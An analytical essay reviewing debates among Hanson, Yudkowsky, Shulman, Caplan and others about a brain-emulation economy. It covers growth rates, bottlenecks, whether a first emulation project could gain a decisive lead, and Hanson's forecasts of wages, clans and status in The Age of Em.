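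In *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015), Hanson expected a transition of less than a decade, after which the economy would double every month or faster. In his more recent forecast, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, the transition lasts roughly a decade and the economy then doubles "every few months or faster". The models of an automated economy support a doubling time of one or two years much better than one of weeks. For the economy to double in weeks, emulations would have to invent much faster production methods as well as replace people in existing ones.

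### What would slow it down

In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson wrote that "it might take months or years to gain regulatory approval", to learn how to sell emulations, and for people to accept them and reorganise around them. Before a hospital could replace its radiologists with cheaper emulations, for example, it would need a licence for the emulations, insurance against their mistakes, and a rule about who signs the reports. These delays would differ between trades, so pay might collapse in bookkeeping while it was still rising in medicine.

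Reorganising a firm takes time even where the law permits it. People learn most of a job by watching and working with colleagues, as Hanson noted, and an emulation's first colleagues would mostly be human. Running the emulation at a hundred times human speed would not help if it spent 99% of its time waiting for them to answer. Paying for speed would be worthwhile once whole departments consisted of emulations. New firms could start that way, so their competition may change an industry faster than old firms can reorganise.

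Hardware might run short much sooner than Hanson's model implies. A commenter on the economics site Econlib (2016) thought monthly doubling quite conceivable, because an emulation needs only hardware, electricity and a building with a data connection. But the owners of emulations would all compete for the same processors. If demand drove the price of one emulation's hardware from $5,000 to $50,000, the doubling time in the earlier example would go from 25 days back to eight months, and chipmakers would collect much of the profit. A computing overhang would postpone the shortage, but once the existing machines were full, the number of emulations could grow only as fast as factories made chips.

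Energy also limits how fast the economy can grow. A power source has to produce as much energy as went into building it before it can supply the energy for its own replacement. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses this energy payback time to set an upper limit on the growth of the whole economy. In its example, a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 a day has a payback time of ten days. If all that energy went into making more panels, their number could double in about a week. With a payback time of one year, the fastest possible doubling would take about eight months, however clever or numerous the emulations were. An economy could grow faster than this for a while by using existing power stations more intensively or by taking electricity from other users, but not for many doublings.

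Physical work would probably change later than office work. At the 2011 debate, an audience member objected that a fast mind would still have to mine ore and build factories at the speed of machinery. Yudkowsky replied that it need not use existing factories, citing laboratories that make proteins to order within 72 hours. Such a route may exist, but making proteins quickly does not show that power stations could be built quickly. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that physical production will speed up later than thinking work, and more slowly. In the first stage, AI directs human labourers and makes them more productive. Robot factories come next, followed by machines that build things at a very small scale, and the supply of physical labour might eventually double in days or weeks.

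During that first stage, pay for some manual work could rise. If emulated architects made designs almost free, more people would want buildings and compete for the same bricklayers. Hanson describes a similar effect from mass-produced cars, which raised the wages of machinists and designers and lowered those of saddle makers. Bricklayers' higher pay would last only until robots could lay bricks, but that might be years after human architects had lost their jobs.

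Of the factors that could slow the change, political resistance is the hardest to estimate. Hanson expected a strong reaction, since voters who object to competition from foreign workers would probably object much more to competition from machines. But he thought a ban in one country would only move the work elsewhere. In his 2012 talk, he called falling human wages "a very robust prediction that only very draconian intervention globally could stop".

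Economic competition would put pressure on any country that banned emulations. If a neighbour's economy doubled every year, it would be 32 times its original size after five years, and the first country might well lift its ban. But even an imperfect ban could slow the change a great deal. As long as each emulation needed thousands of specialised chips, governments could monitor the few places able to run one. Enforcement would become much harder once an emulation could run on a machine that anyone could buy. Governments that acted early could therefore delay the fall in wages by years, at least if the main chip-producing countries cooperated.

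### Would emulations meet the limits that AI meets now?

Software development already shows how a large gain in one task can produce only a small gain in output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. AI tools raised the number of commits, or saved changes to code, by 40% when they only completed lines, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with agents that worked on their own. But MIT Sloan reports that the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. The researchers also found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces and no increase in total use. They attribute the smaller gains in output to human bottlenecks, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up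 for a shortage of the other.

In a standard formula with that elasticity, and with AI and human effort equally important at the start, doubling AI effort raises output by 21%. Even unlimited AI effort raises it by only 26%, because the same number of people still have to decide what to build, check it and release it. Doubling both AI and human effort doubles output. An emulation could supply the human part, since a copy of a good engineering manager can do whatever the manager did, including making the judgements that current tools leave to people. A complete substitute for a worker should therefore avoid most of the bottlenecks inside a firm.

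Human customers would limit how fast the economy could change at first. People did not use more apps in total when developers produced more of them, and apps written by emulations would compete for the same free time. Emulations would eventually buy software, buildings and entertainment for themselves, but the first ones would work mostly for people, and would have to wait while those people read contracts, approved budgets and learned new systems. Output would probably grow fastest in work that emulations could do for one another, such as designing chips and running data centres.

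## Could the first successful project pull far ahead?

Emulations could also work on improving emulation, and the first project with cheap emulated engineers could keep them all for itself. In two posts on Hanson's blog on 22 November 2008, Hanson and Shulman disagreed about how far ahead this would put that project. Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint both posts and the argument that followed in the comments.

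### Hanson's crowded race

Hanson had begun the debate ten days earlier with an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses its tools to build better tools and plans to repeat this in private until it can enter and dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. Engelbart wanted to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones, and in 1968 he showed hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. He understood the coming technology better than almost anyone, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools take thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

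An emulation project would be able to use its own technology to add engineers, which Engelbart could not do, though his tools may have made the engineers he had more productive.

In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson found it hard to see how the first successful project could be much more than a year ahead of its rivals. He could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he expected rivals to be working along similar lines and able to copy the winner's method without starting again. News of the first success would also bring them enormous investment, even if that emulation was very expensive to run. The lead might change hands, because the first team to build an accurate emulation might not be the first to sell one, and the first to sell might not be the first to cut costs much further. Who led at each stage would depend on thousands of production details and on relations with suppliers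 and regulators.

Hanson expected great inequality. The winning project might make trillions of dollars, and its country might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which is about AI in general, estimates that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold in that period. But Hanson thought the overwhelming leads in history came when the losers could not copy the winners. Chimpanzees could not pick up human culture, but hunters could learn farming from their neighbours, and he attributed about half of farming's spread to people who copied the first farmers or had children with them.

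### A project that employs its own product

*Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (Shulman, 2008) starts from the point when an emulated engineer becomes cheaper to run than a human engineer is to hire. Until then, the project relies on thousands of skilled people, who are scarce. Afterwards, it can train one emulated engineer in an unfamiliar subject at high speed and then make as many copies as its computers can run, so its research is limited by hardware rather than by the supply of experts.

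Shulman described the consequences mostly in words, and a reader of the blog asked for equations. His definitions give this one:

ds/dt = h × e(s)

Here s is the emulation research done so far, measured in researcher-years, and h is the amount of computing hardware the project has. The efficiency e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, with a better researcher counting as more than one. The equation gives the rate at which research accumulates, which is the number of researchers at work. Efficiency depends on s because research reduces the hardware each emulation needs. Shulman treated h as fixed in the short run.

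If e rises more slowly than s, each doubling of research takes longer than the last. If e rises in proportion to s, research doubles at a steady pace. If e rises faster than s, each doubling takes less time than the last, and research reaches infinity on a definite date in the equation. In practice, a limit the equation leaves out, such as the physics of computing, would stop the growth first.

Ten times as much hardware would make everything happen ten times faster, but it would not turn one kind of growth into another. A project with shrinking returns would reach the point where research yields little, and would get there in a tenth of the time. Shulman wrote that steady growth needs a very specific relation between e and s, and that ten times as much hardware would turn it into an immediate explosion. He was right about the speed but wrong about the change in the kind of growth.

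### What a week of research would buy

Suppose 2,000 human engineers take ten years to build the first cheap emulation, so that s is 20,000 researcher-years. A million emulated engineers working at human speed would add another 20,000 in 7.3 days. This additional work might yield only minor savings, even though the first 20,000 researcher-years turned a useless model into a worker, because the human engineers will already have made the easiest discoveries.

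The table shows how this hypothetical project would progress under four assumptions about how much efficiency improves each time the research doubles. The hardware stays the same, so the number of engineers grows only as each one needs less computing power to run.

| Gain in efficiency when research doubles | Time for first doubling | Time for third doubling | Efficiency after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
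| 10% | 6.9 days | 23 days | 1.8 times the start |
| 41% | 6.0 days | 12 days | 26 times the start |
| 100% | 5.1 days | 5.1 days | beyond any physical limit |
| 300% | 3.7 days | 0.9 days | infinite in theory after 7.3 days |

The first doubling takes less than a week in all four cases, but the value of a year's lead varies widely. A leader who started a year early has emulations that cost a little over half as much as a newcomer's if each doubling brings a 10% gain, and one twenty-sixth as much if it brings a 41% gain.

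The returns to research also determine whether the lead lasts. Suppose a rival gets its own emulations a year late, with the same hardware, and copies nothing from the leader. In the 41% case, by the end of the rival's first year the leader has improved 51-fold and the rival 26-fold, so the gap has shrunk from a factor of 26 to about two. In the 100% case the gap would stay the same, and with better returns it would widen. Forethought makes the same distinction for whole economies. Two countries that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes, but if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the bigger country's lead grows.

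Nobody can measure these returns before an emulation exists. Shulman argued that they would still be good when emulations first undercut human engineers, because a few thousand people would have been making substantial progress up to that point. This inference is reasonable if their research brought the cost down. If the cost fell mainly because chips got cheaper, the engineers might have made little progress for years.

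Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make emulations vastly cheaper to run without understanding the brain. He thought a team that could make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without driving it insane could also make it more intelligent. But Hanson thought engineers could start by removing unneeded detail and would find later savings harder. If he was right, efficiency would rise steeply and then level off.

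The timing of the easy savings then matters. If computing is the last technology to be ready, human engineers will have to find most of them before an emulation can compete with a person, leaving few for emulated engineers. With a large computing overhang, emulations are cheap from the start, and a million of them could find the easy savings within weeks. The leader's costs might then briefly be hundreds of times lower than anyone else's, although rivals would find the same savings just as easily once they had emulations too.

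Shulman's equation also treats all researcher-years as interchangeable. Yudkowsky questioned this in 2011, saying that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers but not twice as much progress. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, a million people can't do ten years' work in a week. Fast emulations would partly solve this problem. Two thousand engineers running at 500 times human speed would also complete 20,000 researcher-years in 7.3 days, and each would experience ten subjective years. But on current estimates, today's chips could run an emulation at only about five times human speed, so ten subjective years would take two calendar years.

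A million engineers would also need many chips. Shulman thought a government could supply a large share of its country's server farms and run many millions of copies immediately. If chips rent for $2 an hour, a million emulations costing $50 an hour each would use 25 million chips, well over half the forecast world stock of 40 million. At $1 an hour each, the emulations would need only 500,000 chips. So at today's scale, the project would need either a large overhang or most of the world's AI hardware.

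### Would research cost the leader less?

Hanson said Shulman's argument contained "a basic economic confusion". A firm that sells emulations for more than they cost becomes rich, he said, but anyone else who is rich can pay for research too. He pointed Yudkowsky to the concept of opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative use of a resource. If an emulated engineer costs $10 an hour to run and customers would pay $100, an hour of the engineer's research costs the firm the $100 it could have earned, which is also what a rival would pay to hire the engineer.

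Yudkowsky answered that the leader would get its engineers "wholesale instead of retail", and that this advantage would compound. Hanson replied that if buying from oneself at cost were so valuable, firms would join large cooperatives to buy from one another at cost. But conglomerates are usually less efficient than smaller firms unless they benefit from their size in some other way.

Hanson's reasoning is sound for a firm that can sell every hour its emulations work. But he also expected it to take months or years for regulators to approve emulations and for customers to accept them. These delays would make research cheaper for the leading firm, because many extra hours would have no buyer and the firm could use them for research at $10 each.

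A rival could hire the engineers only if the leading project agreed. Shulman argued that the project would have good reason to wait before selling emulations, since sales could reveal its method and turn its monopoly into a competitive market. It could sell the emulations' work and keep the emulations themselves. Yudkowsky gave the example of software companies, many of which sell services and keep their source code private.

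James Miller, the economist whose account of expensive early emulations appeared on the blog the same day, agreed that the leader would get more out of each dollar. But he argued that a rival could raise as much money as it wanted if investors expected it to become profitable, so the leader would have no financial advantage. Shulman replied that this holds only if lenders expect governments and courts to protect their loans, which they might doubt if the winner was likely to become too powerful to sue.

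Miller's argument shows that the need for money alone would not keep rivals out, but they might still be unable to catch up. Without cheap emulations, they would have to spend their money on human engineers, who are limited in number and take years to train. Capital would most help a rival that already had a good emulation and lacked only the computers to run it.

The value of a cost advantage came up again in 2011, when Yudkowsky recalled an analysis by Shulman in which a firm whose emulations ran 10% faster would soon control the whole market. He then cited evidence against it, a study of factories in which productivity varied by a factor of five and the less efficient took ten years to go out of business. Hanson added that even being twice as good at one thing is often not a big advantage, because firms compete on many things at once. Yudkowsky conceded the point "in real life, but only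 because the market is inefficient". By this standard, rivals could survive against a leader with 1.8 times their efficiency, but a 26-fold gap is well outside the range of the factory study.

### Secrets, leaks and governments

The first successful project would keep its advantage only until others could copy its method. Hanson argued in 2011 that firms leak secrets partly by choice. A software company that moves to Silicon Valley knows that departing employees will take its secrets, but it expects to learn as much from its neighbours. If each team has thirty insights that the others lack, no team is far ahead overall. He accepted that a single decisive insight is more likely to stay with one team for a while. In brain emulation, the last missing cell model could be such an insight.

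Shulman's argument didn't require perfect secrecy, because a few months of it might be enough. He noted that companies such as Google keep technical secrets for that long, and armed forces keep some for much longer. The Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union because many of its scientists sympathised with communism, but it was more successful at keeping secrets from Nazi Germany. A commenter on *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* pointed out that even with those leaks, four years passed between the first American and Soviet nuclear tests. In the 41% case above, a four-year lead would bring a hundredfold gain in efficiency.

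Recent experience with AI suggests that rivals may need little information to copy a leading project. According to Forethought, OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how performance improved with more computing, made it much easier for others to build similar systems. Forethought considers copying a fairly convincing objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest. To prevent copying, a government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales abroad.

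Secrecy might become easier once machines do the research. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks and spying would fall sharply because no human would know the important secrets. This applies less well to emulations, which would have human loyalties and grudges. However, Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganism*, expects competition to favour groups whose copies are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Theft would be a greater danger than with human staff, since anyone who copied an emulated engineer's file would get everything that engineer knew.

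The project would also have to pay for its hardware without attracting attention. Shulman suggested that fast emulations could write books, music and computer games, which the project could sell anonymously online. It could also secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and heads of companies. But a million emulations at $1 an hour would cost almost $9 billion a year, and it would be hard to earn that much from anonymous novels and games without anyone asking where they came from.

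Shulman thought it absurd to expect governments to leave a private firm alone. He very much doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the technology would let a firm release it, because of its effects on wages and the military balance. The government would use national security law to take over the project and then give it the computers it needed. If a government found out, the owners would lose control of the project, but the project's lead over foreign rivals might grow.

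Miller feared that this would set off a race between the American and Chinese armed forces. Both would prefer to go slowly and make sure the emulations were friendly, but each would gain by hurrying, whatever the other did. Hanson (2008), in *Total Tech Wars*, objected that such talk can bring about the conflict it describes, because if enough people believe that a technology will decide a total war, everyone else has to treat it that way too. He thought it far better for emulation firms to seek profits and come to depend on one another. He added that governments have wasted a great deal trying to win technological races, partly because they overestimate the benefit of being first.

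Hanson was mainly giving advice, while Shulman was predicting what governments would do. If governments overestimate the benefit of being first, they are more likely to seize a successful project, as Shulman expected. But Hanson's observation counts against Shulman's next claim, that a seized project would use its computers well. At the 2011 debate, Hanson said a country at war would be wise to keep a technology with a strong military use to itself. Otherwise, he thought it would usually gain more by sharing in what the rest of the world was developing.

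### What Hanson granted, and how the audience voted

In *Total Tech Wars*, Hanson wrote that if one group made the last breakthrough in cell models when computers were far cheaper than human workers, it could gain enormous wealth, "to use as they saw fit". Later, in 2011, he publicly conceded to Yudkowsky both this danger and the sharp threshold already described.

Hanson did not accept that fast emulations would by themselves put one team ahead. An audience member asked what would happen if somebody could run a standard brain at twenty times its normal speed. Hanson answered that if no team could do this more cheaply than the others, the whole economy would grow faster and no team would gain a local advantage. He and Yudkowsky agreed that a faster advance is more likely to stay with one group if everything else moves at the same speed as before. That condition matters because a year is a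 short time in today's economy but a long one if world output doubles every month.

The audience at Jane Street voted, before and after the debate, on the motion that first movers would quickly control an exceptionally large share of their world.

| | For (Yudkowsky) | Against (Hanson) |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 45 | 40 |
| After | 32 | 33 |

Hanson won by the usual standard, losing seven votes while Yudkowsky lost thirteen. But he wrote afterwards that this "probably says little about me", because contrarians usually win such debates. The moderator called the count highly unscientific and said that many more people were undecided at the end. The motion covered machine intelligence in general, so a listener could have voted against it and still accepted what Hanson had granted about emulation.

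### What each side has to assume

The first project could pull far ahead only if three conditions held together. It would need enough hardware to run a very large number of emulated engineers, or a smaller number at very high speed. Its method would have to stay secret for longer than the research took to produce results. And each doubling of the research would have to bring a substantial gain in efficiency, probably much nearer 41% than 10%, at least for the first few months. To control the world and not just the market for emulations, the project would also have to turn its wealth into military or political power before other governments responded.

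Hanson's argument holds if any one of these conditions fails. If hardware is scarce, the leader can run only a few engineers. If secrets leak within weeks, rivals soon have the same emulations. If returns are poor, even a year of secrecy brings little advantage. But the conditions are linked. If cell models are the last technology to be ready, computers may already be cheap, nobody will have found the easy savings, and the leader's secret may be only a few rules about how neurons learn. Shulman's argument is then strongest on hardware and returns, but the secret would be hard to keep because one departing engineer could remember all of it.

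## How well can social science predict a society of emulations?

If one project did pull far ahead, its owners could largely decide how emulations lived, and economists would have little basis for predicting the owners' choices. In *The Age of Em* (2016, revised 2018), Hanson assumes that many owners compete, and on that basis forecasts wages, the layout of cities, the status of bosses and even how emulations might swear.

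### Hanson's method

Hanson assumes that people behave as economists and psychologists describe them today, but changes what things cost. Copying a trained worker becomes cheap, travel means sending a file, and a mind can run faster for a proportionally higher price. He then works out what standard theories imply. He told Horgan that forecasters who don't know which technology will arrive next can do this for many scenarios and use betting markets to estimate how likely each one is.

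In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Hanson compared his work to that of historians, who use theory to fill the gaps between documents and fossils. He does the same with fewer facts. Historians may also find a letter that contradicts their theory, but nobody can check a forecast about emulations until emulations exist.

Hanson keeps the problem manageable by assuming competitive markets, a finished transition and minds that nobody can merge or take apart. He also assumes that engineers can make only a limited set of tweaks to a mind and that other AI is still less than halfway to human ability. The assumption that minds can't merge matters most to an economist, because supply and demand require a definite number of workers, each with their own preferences. Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI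 Workshop*, makes the same point about AI systems in general, arguing that the usual assumptions of economics no longer apply if two agents can merge instead of trading.

Hanson claims only moderate confidence. He expects his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10% overall. If the analysis would be useless without those assumptions, these figures imply about a one-in-three chance that they hold. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander quotes the figures in *Book Review*, on his blog Slate Star Codex, but finds them hard to reconcile with the amount of detail in Hanson's book.

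Alexander also doubts the forecasting record that Hanson relies on. Hanson cites John Watkins, an engineer who in 1900 predicted what life would be like a century later. Alexander judged only eight of Watkins's 28 predictions even somewhat correct. Watkins expected English to drop the letters C, X and Q because they were inefficient, and Alexander thinks Hanson risks a similar mistake when he assumes that competition will make institutions efficient.

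### From cheap copies to low pay

Cheap copying would push wages down towards the cost of renting hardware, though perhaps not all the way. Hanson expects almost all wages to be within roughly a factor of four of that cost by the time companies have scanned about a thousand people to compete for jobs and engineers have found about a thousand useful tweaks.

A brilliant lawyer earns more than a mediocre one today because brilliant lawyers are scarce. Hanson argues that if the brilliant one costs no more to copy, both would be equally plentiful and the difference in pay would disappear. In a passage that his colleague, the economist Bryan Caplan, quotes on Econlib, Hanson adds that emulations would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than people do in a similar situation today, because lawyers would no longer cost much more than janitors.

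Wages close to the cost of hardware would not necessarily make an emulation's life unpleasant. Emulations need not go hungry or fall ill, and virtual luxuries would cost them almost nothing. A reviewer of Hanson's book points out that one could just as well call them rich people with high living expenses. Hanson expects them to work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day.

### From copies to clans

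Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan, and expects the thousand most productive clans to earn most of the wages. Firms would know a lot about each clan, because millions of its members would already have done similar work.

This makes it practical to hold a whole clan responsible for its members. If a copy commits a fraud and then ends, a court has nobody left to punish. In his 2012 talk, Hanson suggested that courts might hold the other copies liable, which would give them a reason to watch one another. Lenders could likewise refuse credit to an emulation if another copy in its clan had defaulted on purpose. Hanson concludes from these incentives that clans would become the main units of finance, law and politics, somewhat as families have been in many societies.

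Incentives can't make copies get along, even if they can make them monitor each other. In the book, Hanson expects emulations to trust their clans more than people trust their families or identical twins. He was less sure in his 1994 essay, where he wrote that some families of copies might be very loyal and others might fight constantly. He also claimed there that identical twins who live together differ more than twins reared apart, and inferred that a member of a million-copy family would try hard to be different, even in its values. Hanson has therefore used twins, the closest thing to copies that anyone can study, to support both forecasts.

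### From speed to status

Hanson expects managers to run fast because they have the most coordinating to do. People who work together would want similar speeds, so emulations would cluster into a few speed classes. Fast emulations would also need to be close together. A virtual meeting feels natural only if a signal can travel to the other person and back within a human reaction time, about a tenth of a second. For an emulation running s times faster than a human, the greatest comfortable distance is therefore

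d = (speed of light × 0.1 seconds) / 2s

This gives 15,000 kilometres at human speed, about 940 at 16 times human speed, and 15 at a thousand times. Hanson's figures for the last two are 1,000 and 15. Fast emulations would therefore pay for expensive sites near city centres, while slower ones could live further out.

Hanson then reasons that fast emulations would be, as he told his audience, "basically high class, high status." They would be richer, more senior, and subjectively older, since they would have lived through more. They would also host meetings and tend to win arguments.

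The speed of light determines the distances, but whether others look up to fast emulations depends on psychology. The forecast that they will is plausible, since people today often defer to wealth and seniority. But Hanson also expects emulations to run faster at leisure than at work, so a plumber on holiday might run at a higher speed than his manager. Status would presumably depend on the speed a job required. And if hardware never ran emulations at much more than five times human speed, roughly the limit on today's chips, there would be little room for separate classes.

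### A clear horizon and unclear ground

Hanson opened his 1994 essay by saying that most visions of the future grow vague. He thought emulation was an exception, "like a sight on the horizon much clearer than the terrain inbetween". The outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it because a market can reach the same result in many ways. If hardware rents for $1 an hour and anyone may copy an emulated bookkeeper, bookkeeping will eventually cost little more than $1 an hour, regardless of who is emulated first or whether the change takes two years or twenty.

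For the same reason, knowing the outcome tells us almost nothing about how it will come about. We can't use the bookkeeping calculation to predict what year prices will begin to fall, in what order professions will lose work, or how likely a government is to seize the machines. A student choosing a career needs to know those things much more than the final price of bookkeeping.

Hanson's forecast also covers only a short period of calendar time, so it leaves out most of what a human would live through. He expects the transition to take up to a decade or so, and the settled era to last only a year or two before the economy changes again, into what he told Horgan was "something new, I know not what".

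After the 2012 talk, an audience member asked whether the world could safely reach a society of emulations, since very fast growth might break the system. Hanson replied that if people can't handle rapid change, the economy will grow more slowly, and he would have to forecast a lower rate. This is a good answer about the growth rate, but it doesn't cover a war or coup during the transition, which might leave no competitive market to set wages.

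The way the transition unfolds can also change the society that results. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain, so the earliest originals would be people who accepted that. In 1994 he thought that, if permission to scan them was easier to get, many might be cryonics patients, whose bodies or brains were frozen after death in the hope of revival. If the first few originals gained enough experience to keep most of the jobs, their characters and loyalties would shape the settled society. Bookkeeping would still cost about $1 an hour, but anything that depended on who the originals were would be as hard to predict as the transition itself.

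Even the settled era might not be stable from a human point of view. Hanson hopes that humans could live like retirees, because emulations that seized human property would threaten laws that emulations also rely on. On Econlib, Caplan replied that if each generation of emulations had a 0.5% chance of seizing that property, the chance in one calendar year would be about 40%. This assumes around a hundred generations in that year, or 2,500 subjective years if a generation lasts 25, which is possible at the speeds Hanson describes. Hanson answered that he had offered a reasonable hope, not a guarantee. *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, published by Scientific American, adds that a population crowded into a few giant cities would be extremely vulnerable in war.

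### Why today's averages are a poor guide

According to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review in Reason, Hanson thinks a few hundred to a thousand people, chosen mostly from the world's most productive, could supply the whole population of emulations. A thousand people out of eight billion is one in eight million. If productivity followed a bell curve, the thousand most productive people would all be more than five standard deviations above the mean.

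Selecting so strongly for productivity would also shift any trait correlated with it. If a trait had only a 0.2 correlation with productivity, the originals would average about one standard deviation above the norm for that trait, higher than about 85% of people. With a correlation of 0.5, the average original would rank above more than 99% of people. Surveys of ordinary workers' tastes or temperaments would therefore be a poor guide to those of emulations.

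Hanson allows for this by using studies of productive workers. He predicts that emulations would tend to be smart, conscientious, agreeable, religious, married, and at their best in the morning. This is better than using averages, but the studies cover ordinary workers, and a sample of a few thousand will almost never include anyone who is one in eight million. A pattern that holds between average and good workers may not extend to workers that rare. Some patterns may also have causes that emulation would remove. If early risers do well partly because offices open at nine, they would have no advantage in a firm that could start every copy at its best moment.

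Chance would matter too if only a few originals dominated. Suppose 10% of suitable candidates shared some trait, such as a strong dislike of taking orders. There is a 28% chance that a random group of twelve originals would include no one with the trait, in which case even a trillion copies of them would lack it.

Selection would continue after the scans. Hanson argued in 1994 that investors would look for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", because those people would be most likely to repay their loans. Unlike a child, a copy inherits its original's values almost perfectly, so the population could evolve as fast as factories could build hardware. He expected evolution to favour families of copies that earned the best long-term return on their money and regarded the end of a copy as little worse than forgetting a drunken party. Emulations that were too reluctant to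 copy themselves would shrink as a share of the population, and so would those that made too many copies because they liked the company.

Hanson therefore assumes that each emulation has a human psychology, but that the population as a whole can become very unlike humanity. The better his argument about selection is, the less he can rely on how people usually behave to predict how emulations would.

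### Would owners choose docile workers?

Caplan published ten criticisms in June 2016. His main objection was that Hanson predicts emulations' behaviour from that of ordinary humans, even though only a tiny, hand-picked group would be copied. Caplan asked why owners would not choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. He later wrote on Econlib (2016) that everything depends on which people get emulated, and that no standard academic theory covers this. He thought at least 90% of Hanson's details would be wrong if owners chose robot-like people and enslaved them.

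In another Econlib post (2016), Caplan explained why he expected emulations to be enslaved. Morality and law aside, he argued, an owner's only reason not to treat workers as slaves is uncertainty about what they can do. Copying would remove that uncertainty. An owner could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives, record what they achieved, and then demand the same of every other copy under threat of pain. Caplan expected the law to allow this because most people wouldn't see emulations as human.

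Replying in *Caplan on Age of Em* on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepted that emulations might be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than people today, but thought the difference too small to ruin the comparison. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week, and historians still understand them by analogy with people now. He also argued that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine physical work. He thought the best guide to emulations was the few hundred most productive people alive, and that nobody believes torture would make them more productive. Caplan's counterexample was Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution if they failed to build a bomb.

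Hanson gives another reason in his book to doubt that slavery would be common: low wages would leave a slave owner little to gain. That holds if wages are very close to the cost of hardware, but Hanson allows wages of up to about four times that cost. If hardware cost $1 an hour and a free emulation earned $4, an owner who paid only for hardware could keep $3. *Caplan Debate Status* gives a better reason, which is that the first scans would be destructive, so the first originals would be volunteers who expected good treatment unless somebody killed them against their will.

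The two economists also disagreed about history. In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson reviewed the research on slavery and found no support for Caplan's claim that all emulations would be slaves. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that some of the review's statements were wrong and others disputable. Past slave owners also couldn't test copies of a worker, so even a perfect history of slavery couldn't settle whether Caplan's main argument is right.

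Hanson then challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book. In *Hanson's Predictions*, on his blog Bet On It, Caplan concluded that Hanson was about 80% wrong. Hanson reviewed Caplan's judgments in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* and set aside four that he thought unclear or mistaken. Of the remaining 19, Caplan had accepted seven and rejected twelve, or 63%. Six of the twelve rejections depended on emulations being robot-like. Hanson said that without this premise Caplan would have scored him only 31% wrong, but that requires counting all six disputed claims as correct. With those six left out, Caplan rejected six of 13, or 46%.

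These percentages measure how far two economists agree, not how accurate the forecasts are. They are less useful than knowing which claims Caplan accepted and which he rejected. He accepted that productive teams could be copied whole, that few humans could earn wages in competition with emulations, and that the economy would grow faster, though by a few percentage points a year rather than by doubling every month. He rejected claims about clans, personal identity and open disagreement.

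Caplan is right that the choice of originals is the weakest assumption in Hanson's forecast, but he has no better evidence for his own answer. Hanson asked him to name any highly productive workers who were robot-like in Caplan's sense. Owners might well choose different originals for different jobs, such as docile ones for checking invoices and stubborn ones for research. Such a mixed society would not match either man's description.

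### Would competition remove human traits?

Alexander worried more about what owners would do to emulations than about who would be chosen. Hanson allows only limited tweaks, but Alexander thought these could be enough to change workers radically. They might work like psychiatric drugs aimed at one small part of the brain, and researchers could test them on thousands of copies and restore any that were harmed. Permanent doses of something like a stimulant would keep workers from daydreaming. If employers also controlled the brain's reward system, workers might only ever want to think about their current task. Alexander expected emulations to end up "effectively inhuman", with no interest in love, and he thought Hanson's book was probably wrong because its future wasn't weird enough.

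In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that human traits survived because they were useful, and that competition would keep and adapt most of them. Breaks make people more productive however motivated they are. A wandering mind can notice a problem nobody asked about, and love and friendship help people keep allies. He added that Alexander, who had a demanding job and wrote long essays in his spare time, was the kind of worker an emulation economy would copy.

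Millidge's keynote gives a more general version of this reply. Kindness, anger at cheats, and curiosity evolved under harsh competition, because groups that cooperate can defeat individuals who don't. Millidge expects similar values to last among competing AI systems if no system is much stronger than the rest, and if they gain from trade and can remember how others behaved. Emulations in rival clans might well meet these conditions, but an emulation whose employer controlled its sense of reward would not, because the employer would be too powerful.

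Hanson's reply is weaker for short-lived copies, which he expects to do most of the work, often in tasks lasting about an hour. One study he cites finds that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% a minute and that rest restores about 1% a minute, so people need roughly a tenth of the working day for breaks. But an owner who starts a rested copy every hour doesn't need to schedule breaks. Such a copy also has little need to make friends. Human traits would matter most in the long-lived emulations that learn a trade and from which the others are copied.

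### Groups that sacrifice their members

In a 2010 paper, Shulman suggested that an owner might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour by starting each one with a copy saved at its best moment and deleting the copy afterwards. The owner could also teach a million copies by different methods, keep the best student and delete the rest. Most people would try to escape such treatment, but some might accept it for the sake of a shared purpose. Shulman calls a group of copies willing to accept it a superorganism.

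Cheap copying would then help these groups spread. Suppose an ordinary emulation does $10 worth of work an hour, and competition has pushed its hardware rent up to nearly $10. If a group's fresh copies do $15 worth of work on the same hardware, the group can offer $12 in rent and still make a profit. Ordinary emulations can't match the offer and lose their hardware. A group could start with only a few willing originals, since their copies would multiply as ordinary emulations disappeared.

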